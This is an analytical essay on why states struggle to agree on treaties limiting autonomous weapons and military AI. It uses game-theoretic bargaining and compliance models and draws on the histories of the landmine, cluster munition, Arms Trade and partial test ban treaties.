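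The landmine campaign shows that fewer states can sign a ban than voted to pursue one. In December 1996 the General Assembly voted 156 to 0, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution urging states to pursue a binding ban on anti-personnel mines. A year later 122 states signed a treaty banning them. The United States had promoted the resolution but never joined the treaty.

### Why patient states may hold out

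Cooperation is easier to sustain when states give more weight to their future dealings with each other, as the repeated prisoner's dilemma showed. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon pointed out that this can also make agreement harder to reach. States have to choose among possible agreements before they can enforce one. If they expect an agreement to last for decades, better terms are worth more, so each state has a stronger reason to wait for the other to give in.

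Suppose that A and B can choose between two treaties. One pays A 4 in every round and B 2, and the other reverses these payoffs. Without a treaty each gets 1. A state that breaks either treaty gets 5 once and 1 from then on. The state with the worse terms will comply if

2/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*), or *w* ≥ 0.75.

Neither treaty can last unless both states care a good deal about later rounds. Now suppose that A can accept the worse terms today or hold out for one more round, and that B will give in during that round with probability *q*. Holding out pays when

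1 + *w*(4*q* + 2(1 − *q*))/(1 − *w*) ≥ 2/(1 − *w*), or *q* ≥ (1 − *w*)/(2*w*).

At a weight of 0.8, A should hold out if the chance that B will give in is at least one in eight. At a weight of 0.95, a chance of one in 38 is enough. Patience therefore gives both sides a reason to delay the treaty, even though it would also make the treaty hold.

A state that is content without a treaty loses even less by delaying. If A gets 2 a round with no treaty, as much as under the worse treaty, it loses nothing by waiting and should hold out for any chance of better terms. The United States and Russia are probably closer to this position than Austria or Brazil, because they can keep building autonomous weapons while the talks continue. The talks themselves cost very little, an estimated $348,700 for ten days of meetings. The difference in how much states lose by waiting helps explain why the majority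 made nearly all the concessions on the last night.

Fearon's argument also suggests a less gloomy reading of the dispute over the word "protocol". Governments have no reason to haggle until 3:30 in the morning over a text they expect everyone to ignore, so the dispute is some evidence that they think a protocol would constrain them.

However, the model applies to states that each want some agreement but disagree about which one. The United States has at least described a document it would accept. If Russia prefers no new rules at all, it isn't waiting for better terms, and more talks won't produce a treaty unless its position changes.

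### What high compliance can hide

If the powers eventually agree, they may keep the agreement only because it requires little of them. Scholars including Abram and Antonia Chayes had observed that states generally obey treaties and concluded that punishment plays a small part in compliance. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that states tend to choose treaties they would find easy to obey.

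They judge a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose that a treaty of depth *d* gives each state 2*d* in every round. Cheating brings an extra *d*² once, since the more weapons others have given up, the more a cheat can gain, and then the treaty ends and pays nothing. States will comply if the benefits they would lose later are at least as large as the gain from cheating:

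2*dw*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *d*², or *d* ≤ 2*w*/(1 − *w*).

With a weight of 0.6, states will keep any treaty up to a depth of 3 and break any deeper one. Perfect compliance at depth 1 therefore does not show whether they would comply at depth 4. A deeper treaty needs a stronger penalty, such as the loss of cooperation on other matters.

The ban on blinding lasers has 111 parties and a good record, but it is shallow in this sense. An instrument based on the expert group's September text would probably have an equally good record, because a state can hardly break a rule that allows what it already does. Its supporters could point to full compliance in 2028 or later while the weapons continued to spread.

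The consensus rule pushes treaties toward shallow limits. Suppose that five states would accept depths of up to 0, 1, 4, 5 and 5. A treaty that requires all five will have a depth of 0, whereas three states could join one with a depth of 4. But if the other two own most of the weapons, the deeper treaty may prevent less harm than a modest limit that they accepted.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that organisations can achieve deeper cooperation by starting with the most committed states and admitting others later. This works best when outsiders want something that members have, such as access to a common market. A weapons treaty gives outsiders less reason to join, because they benefit from members' restraint without having to restrain themselves.

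The three routes to an agreement differ both in depth and in whom they leave out.

| Route | Who can block it | Likely depth | Who stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus in the CCW | Any party | As much as the least willing state accepts | States that decline to join a protocol |
| A treaty among willing states | Nobody outside the talks | As much as its members want | Probably the United States, Russia and Israel, and perhaps China and India |
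| A deal between two or three powers | Each of those powers | As much as rivals can check or already want | All other states and armed groups |

### Two bans without the great powers

States have twice gone outside the CCW to negotiate a ban. In 1996, its members could agree only on tighter rules for landmines, so Canada invited governments to write a full ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo but withdrew when the others refused its conditions, including an exception for Korea. In 2006, CCW members failed to start negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway then began similar talks outside the CCW, and the resulting ban opened for signature in 2008.

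The consensus rule later helped supporters of the cluster munition ban. In 2011 the United States and other large producers backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have permitted many cluster munitions made since 1980. The protocol failed after about 50 states opposed it because it would have legitimised weapons their own treaty prohibited.

More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but the Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey linked to the campaign to ban them, now lists only about a dozen as producers or possible producers. Legal trade has almost stopped. During the 2010s the survey usually found only a handful of governments laying new mines. Adam Bower concluded in *Norms without the Great Powers* (2017) that many states outside the mine ban treaty had moved their policies towards it.

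The United States has joined neither the treaty banning anti-personnel mines nor the one banning cluster munitions. Yet it has not used anti-personnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991, apart from one reported incident in Afghanistan in 2002, although it fought two long wars in that time. The mine treaty cannot have caused all of this restraint, because Congress had already halted exports in 1992. But stigma probably made it harder for American forces to start using the mines again. The cluster munition ban also affected American industry. Textron, the last US manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, citing the political climate as well as weak orders.

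This restraint weakened when the weapons became useful again. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022, and both sides have used cluster munitions there. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Britain, Canada and Spain, which belong to both treaties, expressed misgivings about the cluster munitions but continued to support Ukraine and cooperate with the United States.

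The record of countries that stayed out of weapons bans fits norm theory in the wars that the United States expected to survive without the weapons, and fits realism in a war for national survival. It also gives little reason to expect Russia to respect a ban on autonomous weapons if it refused to join.

### When members have a dangerous neighbour

The treaties have also begun to lose members. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munition convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, and Finland and Poland followed in January and February 2026. The defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states had argued that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown too much for them to rule out any useful weapon. Ukraine remained a member but announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty, which has no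 provision for suspension.

About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty after five withdrawals, so it has not collapsed. The states that left gave the required six months' notice instead of secretly violating it. But all five border Russia, which never joined. The treaty lost the members most threatened by an outsider's weapons, as institutionalists would expect of a rule that depends on reciprocity.

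A treaty on autonomous weapons would face this problem sooner. Finland had destroyed about a million mines and needs time to produce or buy new ones, which gives its neighbours some warning. A country that already owns drones might need only a software update to make them autonomous after leaving a treaty. Supporters could ask for a longer notice period or a ban on withdrawal during a war, but governments near Russia might then refuse to join at all.

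A treaty among willing states could do some good without the strongest military powers. Its members could refuse to export restricted weapons or their parts, agree on how to test them, and restrain themselves in conflicts with each other. They could also set conditions for joint operations. A treaty that included Germany, Japan and South Korea would affect far more of the arms industry than one of the same size without them, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of success.

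The willing states could work through the General Assembly, which can open negotiations by majority vote and has adopted a treaty after consensus failed. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented a conference from adopting the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus. Within a week the treaty's supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined in 2020. Russia has not joined, and the United States signed in 2013 but announced in 2019 that it would not ratify.

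### A deal between two or three powers

The most powerful states can sometimes negotiate an agreement among themselves and bring in others afterwards. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the partial test ban in less than two weeks in July 1963, then opened it to all states. France and China refused to join. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but neither programme was large enough to make the three powers resume their own atmospheric tests.

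An agreement among a few states can survive if the states outside it are too weak to upset the military balance, but they can undermine it as they grow stronger. The 1987 ban on ground-launched missiles of certain ranges bound the United States and the Soviet Union when few other states had many of them. By the time the United States withdrew in 2019, it was accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which never joined the ban, had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

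Autonomous weapons look more like the problem of missiles in 2019 than that of nuclear testing in 1963. Paul Scharre wrote in *Army of None* (2018) that at least 30 countries already had defensive weapons that could select and attack incoming threats under human supervision. The analyst Dan Gettinger found that the number of countries producing loitering munitions rose from fewer than ten in 2017 to about two dozen in 2022. Most of these munitions still relied on a person to choose the target, but their makers already had the airframe, sensor and explosive that an autonomous version would need.

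Armed groups could build crude autonomous weapons too. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped grenades from modified commercial drones. Such a group could now add a small computer and a free image-recognition program to its drones. These weapons would probably be unreliable, and few groups could build thousands of them. But even an unreliable weapon could kill civilians if it attacks anyone it recognises as a person.

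The United States and China could still make a deal even though many others could build military AI. They could limit what their forces do near each other, for example in the Taiwan Strait, and leave themselves free elsewhere. Iran's drones would then give neither country a reason to abandon the limit. The two countries could also restrict exports of finished weapons and some components, though Chinese factories make so many ordinary drone parts that a broad restriction would hurt civilian buyers. Neither step would do much to protect people in a war between smaller states.

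The strongest powers matter far more for AI in nuclear command. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia have nearly 90% of the warheads. Those two and China could address most of the danger by agreeing to keep humans in control of launch decisions and some warning systems independent of AI. A treaty signed only by states without nuclear weapons could not do that, even if 150 of them joined.

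Systems that plan whole military campaigns may fall somewhere between drones and nuclear command. If they depend on the largest AI models, a few governments can still decide how armies use them. That control could be brief, because trained models can leak and smaller ones keep improving. The strongest military powers may have only a few years in which an agreement among themselves would cover most of these systems.
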